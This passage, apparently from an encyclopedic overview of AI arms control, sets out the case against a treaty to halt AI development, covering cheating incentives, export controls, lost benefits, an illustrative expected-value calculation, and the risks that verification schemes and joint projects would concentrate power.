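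Supporters also argue that states should not wait for a disaster. An AI accident might lead to quick cooperation, as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 did, but monitoring devices take years to develop, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. Research on verification is therefore worth funding even if a treaty looks unlikely, since it costs little and does not bind anyone.

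### The case against

Many opponents fear cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the greater the military value of breaking a deal, the more detection the deal needs. If a country believed that superintelligence would give it a permanent lead over its rivals, it would be tempted to cheat even at a high risk of discovery, and its rivals might find out too late to respond. A treaty would then help the cheater win by restraining only those who complied. Bessent, for one, says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

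Scher and Thiergart concede that an international agreement might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through export controls and protected its model weights from theft. The American government could then regulate the leading companies alone, at least for a time. This approach would not reassure anyone who fears an accident in an American laboratory, and it would stop working if China caught up or stole the weights.

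Even if everyone obeyed it, a strict treaty halting AI development would also delay whatever medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth better AI might bring. Some people would die of diseases that better AI could have helped to cure. MIRI's draft would reduce these losses by leaving existing models in use, but people would go without the benefits of better models until developers could build them safely, which might take decades.

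The balance between these arguments depends largely on how dangerous an AI race is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a catastrophe at −100 and the benefits of racing at +5. If the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, its expected value is 5 − 10 = −5. A halt that everyone respects still carries a 1% risk, so its expected value is −1. If the rival cheats successfully, the government faces the 10% risk and also loses 20 from falling behind, for a total of −10 − 20 = −30. The halt is better than the race as long as the chance of successful cheating is below about 14%.

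If the race has only a 2% chance of catastrophe, it is worth +3, and the halt is worse even with perfect verification. Better monitoring can therefore win over people who fear AI but distrust China or the United States. It will not persuade those who think the danger is small, but they might still accept a less demanding agreement, such as a duty to report incidents.

Some critics object more to verification than to the limits themselves. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate information and power. A government could use chip monitoring to watch its own citizens, and a device that reports violations might also be able to switch off a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large amounts of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

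A joint project would concentrate more power in one body. If no one else were allowed to build superintelligence, whoever controlled the project could become more powerful than any government. Daniel Deudney had a similar worry about a world state strong enough to disarm everyone. Dividing control among several countries would reduce this risk, but each country would need enough power to stop misuse, so important decisions might need unanimous consent.

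Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out how they want to use AI. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. The incident channel between the United States and China is an example. Such measures are much easier to agree on, but they do not slow AI development. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness can also backfire if it shows rivals that they are nearly level.
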